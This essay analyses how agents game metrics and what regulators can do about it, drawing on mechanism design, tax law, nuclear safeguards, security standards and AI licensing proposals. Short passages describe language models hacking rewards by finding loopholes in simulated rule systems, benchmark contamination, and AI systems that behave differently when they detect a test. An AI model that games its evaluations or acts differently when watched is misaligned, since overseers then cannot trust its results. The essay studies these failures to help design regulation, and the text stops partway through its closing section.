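Secrecy makes mistakes hard to challenge. Houston's school district used ratings from a private company's secret formula to help decide which teachers to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge allowed teachers to pursue a claim that this violated due process, because they had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The company had kept its formula secret for commercial reasons, but a firm that lost its licence under a formula hidden to prevent gaming would have much the same difficulty checking its score. Honest firms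 also can't learn from a score they don't understand, and officials can use hidden criteria to favour a friend.

A lottery creates a different kind of unfairness. If the regulator in the example tosses a separate coin for each plant, two plants that both earn 18 points for valves and 8 for training can receive fee cuts that differ by $200,000.

A regulator can avoid most of the secrecy by publishing every possible criterion in advance, holding a public draw at the end of the year and then releasing the full calculation. Firms can then check their scores and appeal against errors, but nobody can predict the draw. This is close to what Bevan and Hood proposed. A draw still treats equal conduct unequally, so it suits small yearly payments better than a decision to close a plant.

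### General anti-avoidance rules

Vague wording also leaves agents unsure of what will count. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which a court interprets after the event. A firm can plan its actions to comply only narrowly with a rule. Many countries therefore supplement their detailed tax laws with a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which is a standard despite its name. It lets the tax authority cancel the tax benefit of a transaction that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose.

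Ederer and colleagues cite the legal scholar David Weisbach for the view that vagueness reduces the gaming of tax rules. Part of his argument is that a rule that handles a rare case badly does more harm in tax than in most areas of law. Elsewhere the case stays rare, but tax advisers look for such cases and sell them to clients until they become common. A legislature that relies only on rules has to anticipate every such case, so its tax code keeps growing. If it also has a vague standard, it can keep the rules simpler.

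Critics object that the uncertainty hurts honest businesses, because a company with an unusual but genuine deal may have to buy expensive advice or abandon the deal. Large companies cope better, since $2 million in legal fees is worth spending to save $50 million but not to save $50,000. Cautious taxpayers will stay well short of the legal limit, while those that can absorb a loss will go right up to it.

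But a court, unlike a coin, responds to what the taxpayer did, and a more artificial scheme is more likely to lose. A standard can therefore deter even a company that doesn't mind risk, provided that losing is expensive. Canada adopted a general anti-avoidance rule in 1988, but until 2024 a company that lost under it generally owed only the tax it had tried to avoid, plus interest. Ignoring interest and fees, a scheme was worth trying however small its chance of success. Amendments passed in 2024 added a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit, unless the taxpayer discloses the transaction. By the same calculation as in the licensing scheme, an undisclosed scheme still pays on average unless the tax authority has at least an 80 per cent chance of finding it and winning.

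The Supreme Court of Canada first interpreted the rule in 2005, when it decided that taxpayers should get the benefit of the doubt where abuse is unclear. This weakens the deterrent effect of vagueness. The government won four of the six cases the court decided between then and 2023. The last involved Deans Knight, a company with about $90 million of unused tax deductions. Canadian law restricts such deductions when someone takes control of a company, which usually means acquiring a majority of the votes. An investor arranged to steer the company without acquiring that majority. The Tax Court ruled for the company in 2019, but an appeal court ruled for the government in 2021. The Supreme Court agreed with the government in 2023 by seven votes to one, 14 years after the first disputed tax year.

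The standard covered a transaction the detailed rules had missed, but three courts needed years to settle what it meant. Court cases are poor evidence of deterrence, because the schemes companies abandoned never came before a judge.

Vagueness helps the designer only if someone other than the agent decides what the words mean. English ambulance services decided which of their own calls were life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* describes similar freedom in later NHS incentives for vaccinating frontline staff against flu. A hospital could count student nurses among the vaccinated but leave them out of the staff total.

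### Several metrics, or metrics chosen afterwards

Manheim treats secrecy and randomness as two of many options, which also include diversifying the measures. If a school's rating covers only reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep teaching it. Several measures that conflict with each other are also harder to game, though Manheim notes that their complexity makes it harder for the designer to spot gaming.

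Using several measures may restrain large companies less than small ones. Suppose it costs $50,000 to work out how to game one measure, and the method then works at every plant. Gaming ten measures would cost a firm with one plant $500,000, but a company with forty plants would spend only $12,500 per plant.

The designer can also settle part of the metric after agents have acted, for instance by dropping a measure they have obviously gamed. An agent that expects this has less reason to spend money on gaming, even if it isn't risk-averse. But feedback comes late, and agents may suspect favouritism. They also know whom to influence and when, since one official's choice of weights could decide who gets a licence worth $3 million. Manheim suggests explaining the procedure beforehand and giving the choice to someone with no direct involvement, or using a lottery whose terms the designer has fixed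 in advance.

Manheim's other suggestions include trying to game a metric before introducing it, adding human judgement, and setting a minimum standard instead of rewarding ever higher scores. Each has a weakness. For example, people flatter those who judge them, and when the law limited crews' working hours, airlines scheduled crews close to the limit. He concludes that it is sometimes better not to measure at all. He rates how the options affect fairness, simplicity and the risk of corruption, but does not estimate how much gaming each would prevent. Most of his examples concern employees and students rather than well-resourced organisations.

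### Overseeing AI by inquiry

Gasser and colleagues want AI regulators to spend less effort on finding the right test and more on checking whether their tests still work. When a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, stops working, the usual response is to write a harder one, but developers then adapt to that too. OpenAI, for example, disclosed when it released GPT-4 that questions from several benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data. Gasser and colleagues would treat such a failure as evidence about how developers respond to oversight, and ask why anyone had trusted the benchmark.

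One proposal is a permanent body that looks for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading models' scores bunching together, or test gains that don't carry over to real use. Several evaluators with different incentives would report separate measures instead of one overall score. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. Regular reviews would bring together engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.

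The expiry date is probably the most useful of these ideas, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an old test. But a test could lapse before anyone had agreed on a replacement, and a developer that disliked the test would have a reason to delay that agreement. Regulators would still have to decide whether a company may release a particular model. A review panel can make that decision without a fixed pass mark, but a large developer can afford to send experts to every meeting, and most users can't. Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions cannot yet work this way, and leave open which bodies should do it.

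Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026) argues for a standardised, independently verified system to track the harms that AI causes. A body that checks whether benchmarks still predict harm would need a consistent record of harms to compare them with, even if the benchmarks themselves were secret, random or vague. If developers supplied the reports and decided what counted as a harm, they would have the same freedom ambulance services had when they classified their own emergencies.

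## What no mechanism can guarantee

A regulator that drops a failing test to look for a better one assumes that one exists. Sometimes a theorem shows that no rule of a certain type can do what the regulator wants. Sometimes a rule would work but would cost more than the gaming it prevents. And sometimes nobody has described the goal well enough to say whether a rule would achieve it. People say "gaming cannot be eliminated" in all three cases, but each case calls for a different response. The regulator may be able to avoid the theorem's conclusion by changing one of its assumptions, and a high cost may fall, but spending more will not protect a part of the goal that nobody has thought of.

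### Voting on three options

The best-known impossibility theorem in this field is about voting. Suppose a committee of seven has to choose whether accident records, inspections or training records will decide licences. Each member votes for one, and a tie goes to training records, which the regulator already uses. Three members like training records best, three like inspections best, and the seventh prefers accident records, then inspections, then training records. If everyone votes honestly, training records and inspections get three votes each, and training records win the tie. The seventh member gets a better result by voting for inspections, which then win by four votes to three.

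A run-off between the top two would remove this temptation, because the seventh member could still support inspections in the second round. But it would create temptations in other elections. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under any voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, unless one voter always decides alone. Their theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, that at least three options can win, and that the rule doesn't involve chance.

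Relaxing any one of these assumptions may make honesty the best choice. Suppose a committee of five is deciding how much accidents should count, and each member prefers figures closer to their own ideal. The members want 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80 per cent, and the rule picks the middle figure, 30. The member who wants 50 can change the result only by naming a figure below 30, which moves the result further from 50. If the rule took the average instead, the member who wants 80 could raise the result from 38 to 42 by asking for 100. Drawing one ballot at random also makes honesty the best choice, but it lets a single eccentric member decide one time in five. Payments can also make honesty the best choice, as in the auction of radio licences, provided nobody can bid under a false name.

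The theorem doesn't show how often dishonest voting benefits the voter, or that it does any harm. In the committee of seven, the dishonest vote produced the measure that a majority preferred to either alternative. The theorem also has little bearing on licence applicants, who all want the same thing. The regulator knows their preferences but not how safe they are. If it relied on their word alone, every firm would make whatever claim earned a licence. To tell them apart, it needs evidence that some of them cannot produce.

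### Agents that can tell only some lies

Much of mechanism design relies on the *revelation principle*, which Gibbard was also the first to formulate, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. It holds that any outcome a mechanism achieves can also be achieved by a mechanism in which every agent reports truthfully. The designer works out what each type of agent would do under the original rules, then builds a new mechanism in which agents report their type and the mechanism takes those actions for them. If an agent's best plan was to exaggerate, the new mechanism already gives it the result of exaggerating, so it has no reason to lie. A researcher can therefore prove that no mechanism reaches a goal by showing that no truthful mechanism does.

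*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) examined when this principle holds if agents differ in which lies they can tell. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restates their example of how it can fail with three types of agent. In a licensing version, plants are unsafe, adequate or excellent, and each can make itself look at most one grade better than it is. The regulator wants to license the adequate and excellent plants.

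If a regulator licenses every plant that looks adequate or better, unsafe plants make themselves look adequate and get licensed. Licensing only plants that look excellent keeps the unsafe ones out, because they can't fake that grade, but adequate plants can, so they still get licensed. The stricter rule sorts the plants perfectly, but only because the adequate ones exaggerate. No rule based on honest grades can do the same, since it would have to license plants that report "adequate", and unsafe plants can copy that report.

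So a regulator who insists on honest reports may do worse than one who expects exaggeration and raises the pass mark to allow for it. The example doesn't rule out reaching the goal.

Green and Laffont found that requiring honesty does not further limit what a regulator can achieve under what they called the nested range condition. Under this condition, if an unsafe plant can pass as adequate and an adequate one can pass as excellent, the unsafe plant must also be able to pass as excellent. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes a case that meets the condition, in which agents can hide good evidence but not fabricate it. The condition can also hold when the regulator has no useful options. If unsafe plants could look excellent, no rule could keep them out without rejecting everyone, so requiring honesty would make the regulator no worse off.

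Strausz shows that the designer can restore honest reporting by specifying which evidence an agent must present. An adequate plant reports that it is adequate, and the regulator licenses it only if it produces the file of an excellent plant. An unsafe plant can also claim to be adequate but can't produce that file, just as someone with $10 can claim to have $20 but can't hand over $20. The reported grade is now true, but the file still makes an adequate plant look excellent.

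Another impossibility result depends on which payments the designer may use. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) shows that, without a charge for approval, any rule that both scores an agent's report and uses it to decide on approval leads to misreporting. Adding the right charge restores truthfulness. If a licence is worth $3 million to a firm and costs $3 million, the firm gains nothing by exaggerating to get one. But the regulator would have to know what the licence is worth to the firm.

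Even when a good rule exists, the regulator may struggle to find it. With three grades there are eight ways to decide which reported grades earn a licence, but with forty there are more than a trillion. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even if there are only two outcomes and all agents have the same preferences. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though a regulator may still find a good rule for its own case.

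### When escaping a penalty costs less than paying it

A fine does not deter anyone who can avoid it cheaply. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2001), a firm can avoid any penalty by spending an amount X on bribing or intimidating judges and regulators, or on delaying the case. Unlike spending on concealment, which lowers the chance of detection, this spending defeats the fine itself. No firm will pay a fine larger than X, so X is a ceiling on the penalties a government can use.

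Suppose precautions cost a plant $1 million a year and cut its chance of a serious accident from 10 to 2 per cent. An inspector has a 50 per cent chance of noticing if the precautions are missing. The government can choose between three rules, and each needs a different minimum fine to make precautions worthwhile.

| Rule | When the firm pays | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | An inspector finds precautions missing | $2 million |
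| Negligence | An accident happens and precautions were missing | $10 million |
| Strict liability | Any accident happens | $12.5 million |

If X is $20 million, all three rules work. If X is $5 million, only regulation works, because the firm would rather spend $5 million than pay either of the larger fines. If X is $1 million, none of them works, because a 50 per cent chance of having to spend $1 million is cheaper than taking precautions.

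Suppose X stays at $20 million however large the company is, because the same lawyers and political contacts can protect all its plants. For a company with five plants, the minimum fines rise to $10 million, $50 million and $62.5 million, so only regulation works. For a company with forty plants, the smallest of the three is $80 million, so no rule works.

Regulation can be worse than no rule at all because it requires precautions at every plant, including those where they achieve nothing. If precautions cost $1 million a year per plant and prevent an average of $4 million of harm a year at plants where they work, requiring them everywhere costs more than it saves when they work at fewer than a quarter of plants. Where firms can defeat any rule, a new rule only gives them a reason to spend money on defeating it.

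The figures in the table assume that a firm can wait until it faces a fine before it spends X, although Glaeser and Shleifer describe the spending as an investment made in advance. A firm that had to pay in advance would do so only if X were less than the cost of complying. This cost is $1 million under regulation or negligence. Under strict liability with the smallest fine that works, it is $1.25 million, because a careful firm still has a 2 per cent chance of an accident and the fine. Large, rare fines are therefore most vulnerable to influence that a firm can buy once it faces a fine.

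Glaeser and Shleifer use the model to explain why the United States began to replace lawsuits with regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917. Railroads and industrial companies had grown enormously, and courts often failed the people these companies injured. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40 per cent received nothing. The timing fits, but the model assumes that a regulator is as hard to corrupt as a judge. Where regulators are easier to corrupt, the case for regulation is weaker. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Shleifer, Glaeser and Scheinkman, 2003) extends the argument to differences in wealth and political power, and reports some cross-country evidence consistent with it.

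### Security without punishment

Some systems, such as Bitcoin, cannot punish anyone, so they have to make every attack too expensive to attempt. Anonymous computers maintain Bitcoin's record of payments, called a blockchain, and add a new block about every ten minutes. Douceur's result on false identities implies that the system can't safely count participants, so it counts computing power instead. Anyone who controls a majority of that power can rewrite recent payments and spend the same money twice.

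Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, works out what this protection must cost. Let N be the amount of honest computing power, c the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and p the reward for adding the block. Anyone can join, so people keep adding computers until the total cost equals the reward:

Nc = p.

An attacker who runs A times as much power as the honest participants for t blocks spends AtNc. If a successful attack is worth V, the system is safe only if

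AtNc > V.

Together these give

p > V/(At).

Bitcoin's reward for every block has to rise in proportion to what an attacker could gain. In recent years it has been about $250,000 per block. If an attack takes as much computing as ten blocks of honest work, it costs $2.5 million. Protecting against an attack worth $1 billion would require a reward of $100 million per block, or more than $5 trillion a year. The attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks it adds, so under ideal conditions the attack has no net cost.

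Budish contrasts this with a bank that can call the police. The same police can protect many banks, and the threat of prison deters robbers without the government having to imprison most of them. A blockchain without such help has to pay for all its own security all the time.

Security costs much less if attackers lose their equipment or a deposit. Budish estimates that such a loss would make an attack a thousand to ten thousand times as expensive, which may explain why the largest cryptocurrencies have survived. But equipment loses its value only if the currency collapses, which also hurts honest users. Confiscating the attacker's deposit would be better. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that this can work if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of all deposits, honest depositors stay active, and messages arrive within a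 known time.

If honest participants may go offline and the attacker controls half the resources, no system can reliably punish only the attacker. The attacker can behave exactly like an honest group that never received anyone else's messages. People who join later see two conflicting records and cannot tell which group cheated.

A licensing authority knows who its applicants are and can usually punish them, so Budish's result doesn't apply to it directly. But a regulator whose only defence is to make each test hard to game is in a similar position. If the value of a licence rises tenfold, gaming the test has to become ten times as expensive to deter applicants.

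### Goals that nobody has fully described

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation that matters. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that what matters then is who has the right to decide in the situations it leaves out.

Suppose the safety score gives marks for the share of a plant's operators who have completed training. A company then starts running its plants remotely, with one trained operator and a lot of software. It gets full marks, although nobody has checked the software. If the company has the authority to interpret the rule, it will keep the marks. If the regulator has that authority, it may withdraw them, but companies may then hesitate to invest in anything new because the regulator could change the terms after they have spent the money.

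This gap would be easy to close once somebody noticed it, but the regulator can't know how many others it hasn't noticed.

### Selecting too strictly

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how much harm an unknown gap between a metric and its goal can do. It models the metric as the goal plus a gap, and examines what happens as a designer selects an ever smaller share of the highest scores. The result depends on how often very large gaps occur (the *tail* of the gap).

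If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, stricter selection keeps helping, as in the earlier example where plants scoring 90 were safer than those scoring 70. The selected plants get safer, although the score becomes a weaker guide to the differences among them. If very large gaps are common enough, stricter selection eventually becomes useless or harmful.

Suppose there are 10,000 plants, with an average true safety of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A hundred of them, as safe on average as the rest, have found a loophole that adds 100 points to their scores. The other plants' scores equal their true safety. If the regulator selects the top half by score, their average safety is 68. In the top 5 per cent it is 77, but in the top 2 per cent it falls to 73. The top 1 per cent are the hundred plants with the loophole, and their average safety is 60, the same as if the regulator had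 chosen at random. If unsafe plants are more likely to look for loopholes, so that these hundred have an average safety of 40, choosing the top 1 per cent is much worse than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the goal. By this formula, a regulator whose metric has a correlation of 0.9 should select at least about half the plants. To select only the top 1 per cent safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is better treated as a warning than as a rule. In the example where the loophole is unrelated to safety, the correlation is only 0.71, so the regulator would have to accept nearly every plant, yet selecting the top 5 per cent works well.

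Their main results assume that the gap is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap, stricter selection still improves the goal. But they also construct a case in which the largest gaps tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so stricter selection pushes the goal towards its minimum. In one version, once the cut-off score is high enough, doubling it cuts the average value of the goal to about a quarter. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in this case when very large gaps are rarer.

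Neither paper includes an adversary, who could create large gaps deliberately. A regulator can limit the damage by capping what any one item adds to the score. If the loophole in the example could add only ten points, the top 1 per cent would have an average safety of about 86 instead of 60. A company could still get round the cap by finding several loopholes.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to AI training. They argue that developers cannot fully capture what they want in a training objective, or predict when further training towards it will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Their case depends on harmful gaps being common. The mathematics shows what follows from each type of gap but not how common each type is, so somebody has to measure which type a real metric has.

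### Cheaper searches for loopholes

Finding loopholes used to take experts. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether language models could do it in simulations of 32 real rule systems. They removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, then trained models by rewarding them for good outcomes under the remaining rules. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the main model found strategies that matched about 61 per cent of the removed amendments. Making the penalties up to twenty times as heavy delayed these discoveries but had little effect on their number.

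These loopholes were already public, so the model may have read about some of them. Without the extra training, it matched 54 per cent when given the same number of attempts. Another language model simulated the outcomes and judged the matches. The study is therefore better evidence that models can easily search a rule book than that they could defeat a real institution.

Regulators can run the same search on a draft rule. Suppose a draft has 20 loopholes and each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The regulator's search would leave eight on average, and a firm's independent search would then find about five of those. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same loopholes, which favours the regulator because it searches first. A firm with a better model or a larger budget will find more of what the regulator missed. Liu and colleagues also warn that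 experts have to check whether the suggested loopholes are real.

Cheap search also gives small firms some of the gaming ability that only large firms could afford before. If it narrows the gap in gaming ability between firms, scores will become more informative, as Frankel and Kartik's model implies, but they will become less informative if it mostly helps firms that already have specialists.

### When gaming can be eliminated

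Gaming disappears if every agent, including the richest, does better without it. The simplest case is a metric that agents can raise most easily by doing what the designer wants, such as the score on a well-designed emergency drill.

A metric can also work when good agents can raise it more easily than bad ones can. In the early models of evidence, as *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) describes them, an agent could produce a piece of evidence either without difficulty or not at all. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a difference in difficulty can be enough. In his example, education reveals which workers are more able because abler workers find it easier, even if it teaches them nothing.

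Suppose a licence is worth $3 million, and each extra point on the score costs a safe plant $40,000 and an unsafe one $100,000. Both start 35 points below the pass mark. A safe plant spends $1.4 million to get the licence, but an unsafe plant doesn't try because it would have to spend $3.5 million. The score separates the two completely, though safe plants may waste a lot of money on it.

A well-resourced adversary can break this arrangement. If a large company with unsafe plants can game a point for $30,000, it can pass by spending $1.05 million. To keep it out, the regulator would have to set the pass mark more than 100 points above the start. Reaching that mark would cost a safe plant over $4 million, so no safe plant would apply either.

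The regulator could instead require each firm to pay a deposit, which it loses if its plant has a serious accident. Suppose the deposit is $16 million, and the chance of such an accident during the licence period is 20 per cent for an unsafe plant and 2 per cent for a safe one. The deposit then costs an unsafe plant $3.2 million on average, more than the licence is worth, and a safe plant only $320,000. But a firm that could afford to lose only $10 million would still apply with an unsafe plant. Danau and Vinella identify conditions under which using later evidence achieves the ideal result even when the agent can lose only a limited amount. By Glaeser and Shleifer's argument, the deposit in this example deters unsafe firms only if getting it back through influence would cost them at least $15 million.

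Instead of waiting for accidents, the regulator can pay to check some claims. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) shows that honest reporting can be an equilibrium of such a mechanism, assuming a check always reveals the truth.

Lower stakes can eliminate gaming when it has a fixed cost. If a loophole costs $50,000 to find and a better score is worth $40,000 per plant, a firm with one plant won't look for it. But a company that can use the same loophole at forty plants would gain $1.6 million. To deter that company, the total value of better scores across all its plants has to be less than the cost of finding the loophole, and has to fall further as searching gets cheaper.

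Gaming can therefore be eliminated in some settings, but not in Frankel and Kartik's model, where the designer has only one score, gives it some weight, and can neither check it nor punish anyone later. That model does not describe a regulator who can demand a deposit or wait for better evidence.

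## How a design document can state these limits

A regulator that can demand a deposit should expect less gaming than one that relies on a single score. Large firms will soon work out which kind of regulator they face, but the people who live near the plants depend on what the regulator publishes. Its design document could include a *limits statement*, a short passage on how much gaming the designer expects, who is likely to do it, and what the regulator will do if there is more than expected.

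A useful limits statement answers six questions:

- Who is the assumed adversary, and how much can it spend?
- Which kinds of gaming does the scheme defend against, which does it leave out, and why?
- What does it cost to game the metric, how likely is the designer to notice, and where do those figures come from?
- How much gaming will remain, and who will bear the harm?
- What would show that the metric has stopped working?
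- What happens then, who decides, and by when?

Several fields already publish parts of such a statement, though none of the examples below answers all six questions.

### Security sections in internet standards

Engineers define how computers communicate over the internet in documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Every RFC must have a section on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets rules for these sections, which had often been weak. Its key requirement is that authors describe "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)". For attacks in scope, authors must say which ones the design stops and which still work. They must consider at least a fixed list of attacks, including eavesdropping and forged messages, and should describe the risk that remains with all protections in place.

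The rules start from a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker can do. In the usual one for the internet, the attacker controls almost the whole network between two computers and can read, delete or forge any message, but has not broken into either computer. A threat model has to exclude some attacks, because an attacker with enough determination and money can defeat nearly any system. Rescorla and Korver wanted authors to be frank. In their sample text on an old password system, they write that making people wait between guesses helps "only to the extent that attackers are impatient".

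A reader can compare the listed attacks with their own situation. For example, a hospital worried about intruders on its own computers can see that a standard based on the usual threat model won't stop them. But authors don't have to estimate an attacker's budget or chance of success, and a threat model can go out of date. Arkko and Farrell later proposed additions to the 2003 model.

A licensing authority could write its own fixed list, which might include forged records, clean-ups before an announced visit, dangerous work moved to contractors, repeat applications and pressure on inspectors.

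### Grading products by the attacker they resist

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, comes closer to stating a budget. Evaluators give each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. For example, an attack might need seven weeks (7 points), one expert (6), documents that the maker shares only in confidence (3), a few hours with the product (1) and specialised equipment (4). Its score of 21 puts it within reach only of attackers rated "High". A product with this weakness can pass at the fourth of five levels, which requires resistance to "Moderate" attackers, but not at the fifth. For each level, the standard names both the attackers a product should resist and the stronger ones who may still succeed.

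One of its examples is a system in which users choose a four- to six-digit number as a password. If a user picks four digits, the system's rules leave 5,026 possibilities. An attacker can try 60 an hour without locking the terminal, so finding the password takes about 42 hours on average. The standard gives this attack one point. A product fails at every level if any successful attack on it scores below 10.

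The standard acknowledges that the points are "not mathematically proven" and that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than separately. It also excludes flaws in the cryptographic algorithms themselves. Evaluators need not look for attacks beyond the level they are testing, and in FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, the Swedish certification body asks them to report only those one grade above it. A short list of remaining weaknesses is therefore little evidence of what a much stronger attacker would find. Buyers usually can't read the full evaluation report.

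A rating can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change. If someone releases a free tool that does an expert's work, the attack above loses its six points for expertise and drops from "High" to "Moderate". Governance metrics have the same problem, because language models are making it easier to search for loopholes.

### Detection targets in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its glossary of safeguards terms states how much material matters and what chance of detection inspectors aim for. For plutonium the amount is 8 kilograms, about enough that the agency cannot rule out a bomb. The common targets are a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors work out how many containers to check from

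n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, so a state would have to empty four. Inspectors need to check 44 containers for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, 16 for a 50 per cent chance, and 6 for a 20 per cent chance.

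The IAEA warns that the real chance of detection may be lower because the instruments must also detect an emptied container. If they do so 80 per cent of the time, checking 44 containers gives an 83 per cent chance instead of 90. The state could also take 80 grams from every container. Every container sampled would then be missing material, but the instruments would have to detect a shortfall of 4 per cent. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* lists equal diversion and constant mass among the assumptions behind such calculations. The IAEA also lists ways to hide a diversion, such as installing dummy fuel or borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

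Outsiders can check the formula, the amounts and the usual false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. But the agency keeps its plan for each state internal, so they cannot check which target applies to which country or find out how likely the agency is to catch a particular state. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a state that knew where the target was only 20 per cent would know where to steal. The agency's published conclusions don't include this information either. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan, which is that the items under safeguards "remained in peaceful activities".

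### Estimates of unpaid tax

Tax authorities publish something close to an estimate of residual risk. The *tax gap* is the difference between the tax that people and firms owe and what they pay, and it includes honest mistakes as well as evasion. HMRC (2026), the British tax authority, put it at 6.4 per cent of the tax due for 2024–25. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (ICAEW, 2026) gives the amount as £59.2 billion and quotes HMRC's advice to treat such figures as "a long-term indicator of compliance".

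HMRC had just raised its estimate of the previous year's tax gap from £46.8 billion to £52.8 billion. This was the third year running of large upward revisions, and HMRC now rates the uncertainty of more than a third of the gap as "high", according to Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up* (2026). For the taxes that employers collect through payroll, HMRC has rated the uncertainty as "medium" for small and mid-sized businesses and "very high" for large ones. These estimates are therefore least certain for the employers with the most resources, although HMRC's estimate for people who hide from the tax system altogether is just as uncertain.

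In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates part of the gap from audits and adds an allowance for what the auditors missed. The method, called detection-controlled estimation, uses differences between auditors. If one finds an average of $10,000 on a set of returns and another finds $5,000 on similar ones, the second has probably missed about half. If the first also missed something, the corrected total is still too low. According to the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, this allowance nearly doubled the estimate of tax lost when individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The GAO found that the IRS had not investigated why auditors miss so much, and did not know whether the allowance was too high or too low. In July 2025 the IRS told the GAO that it was developing a new method and planned to use it in a report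 due in summer 2026.

Readers can follow the revisions and see which parts are weakest, but they can't check the estimates against the true figure. HMRC calculates the tax gap, and TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) points out that it is also a key measure of HMRC's own performance and that the government's spending plans depend on reducing it. That gives HMRC a reason to produce a low figure, but its recent revisions have raised the estimate.

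### The attackers an AI developer leaves out

AI developers have started to name the attackers they don't claim to stop. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, set a security standard meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the company's more dangerous models. The standard left out state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because, it said, further testing should confirm that the models would add little to the harm they could already do.

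This follows the RFC rule about exclusions and reasons, and a customer who fears a hostile government can see that the standard doesn't cover that threat. But the policy gave neither a budget for the attackers nor a probability of theft. Budgets can be specified, as the research organisation RAND did in 2024 when it divided attackers on AI developers into five classes, from amateurs with up to $1,000 to state operations with up to $1 billion.

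The exclusions also concern outsiders who want to steal a model. Gaming is a different problem, because a developer often runs the tests that determine which safeguards its own models need. A statement of those tests' limits would have to treat the developer as a possible adversary.

### A proposal for licensing AI systems

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) does treat developers this way. It proposes a separate licence for each use of an AI system, such as in a particular hospital. The system would be scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records, and would have to reach a threshold on all five. The proposal lists three defences against metric gaming: a high score in one area cannot make up for a low one in another, evidence must support every score, and regulators can change the thresholds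 once they detect gaming.

| Question | What Saparning provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Hostile developers, deployers and auditors | Budget and skill |
| Attacks | Systems tuned to pass tests, withheld evidence, fake audits, altered records | Attacks the scheme doesn't cover |
| Cost and detection | No figures | Both estimates and their basis |
| Remaining gaming | Insurers would price the risk of harm | How much gaming would remain |
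| Signs of failure | Serious incidents, inaccurate evidence, changes to the system | A check that scores still predict harm |
| Response | Public suspension or withdrawal of the licence | A deadline for the decision |

The proposal is strongest on what happens after a failure, where it is more specific than RFC 3552 or Common Criteria. Its weakest claim is that the evidence requirements prevent metric gaming. Each file would carry a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that a report is the one the auditor submitted, but not that it was true. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading could have given the false report a valid hash.

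Separate thresholds make gaming harder. If an unsafe system has an independent 50 per cent chance of gaming each of the five, it passes all of them about 3 per cent of the time. But the proposal doesn't limit repeat applications, and the chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts is 47 per cent. For dangerous uses, Saparning also requires the lower end of each score's margin of error to clear the threshold. This makes an unsafe system less likely to pass by luck, but it doesn't protect against a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

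The scoring rule needs a correction too. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet a system passes by scoring *above* the threshold. He presumably intends safer systems to score higher.

Most of this is easy to fix, since Saparning calls itself a blueprint. It could replace its claim of prevention with the narrower claim that nobody can secretly alter evidence after submitting it, and then list the kinds of gaming that remain.

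### Rewriting the claim for the licensing scheme

The regulator of chemical plants might describe its safety score like this:

> The safety score is robust against gaming. It combines several kinds of evidence, and the agency will monitor compliance closely.

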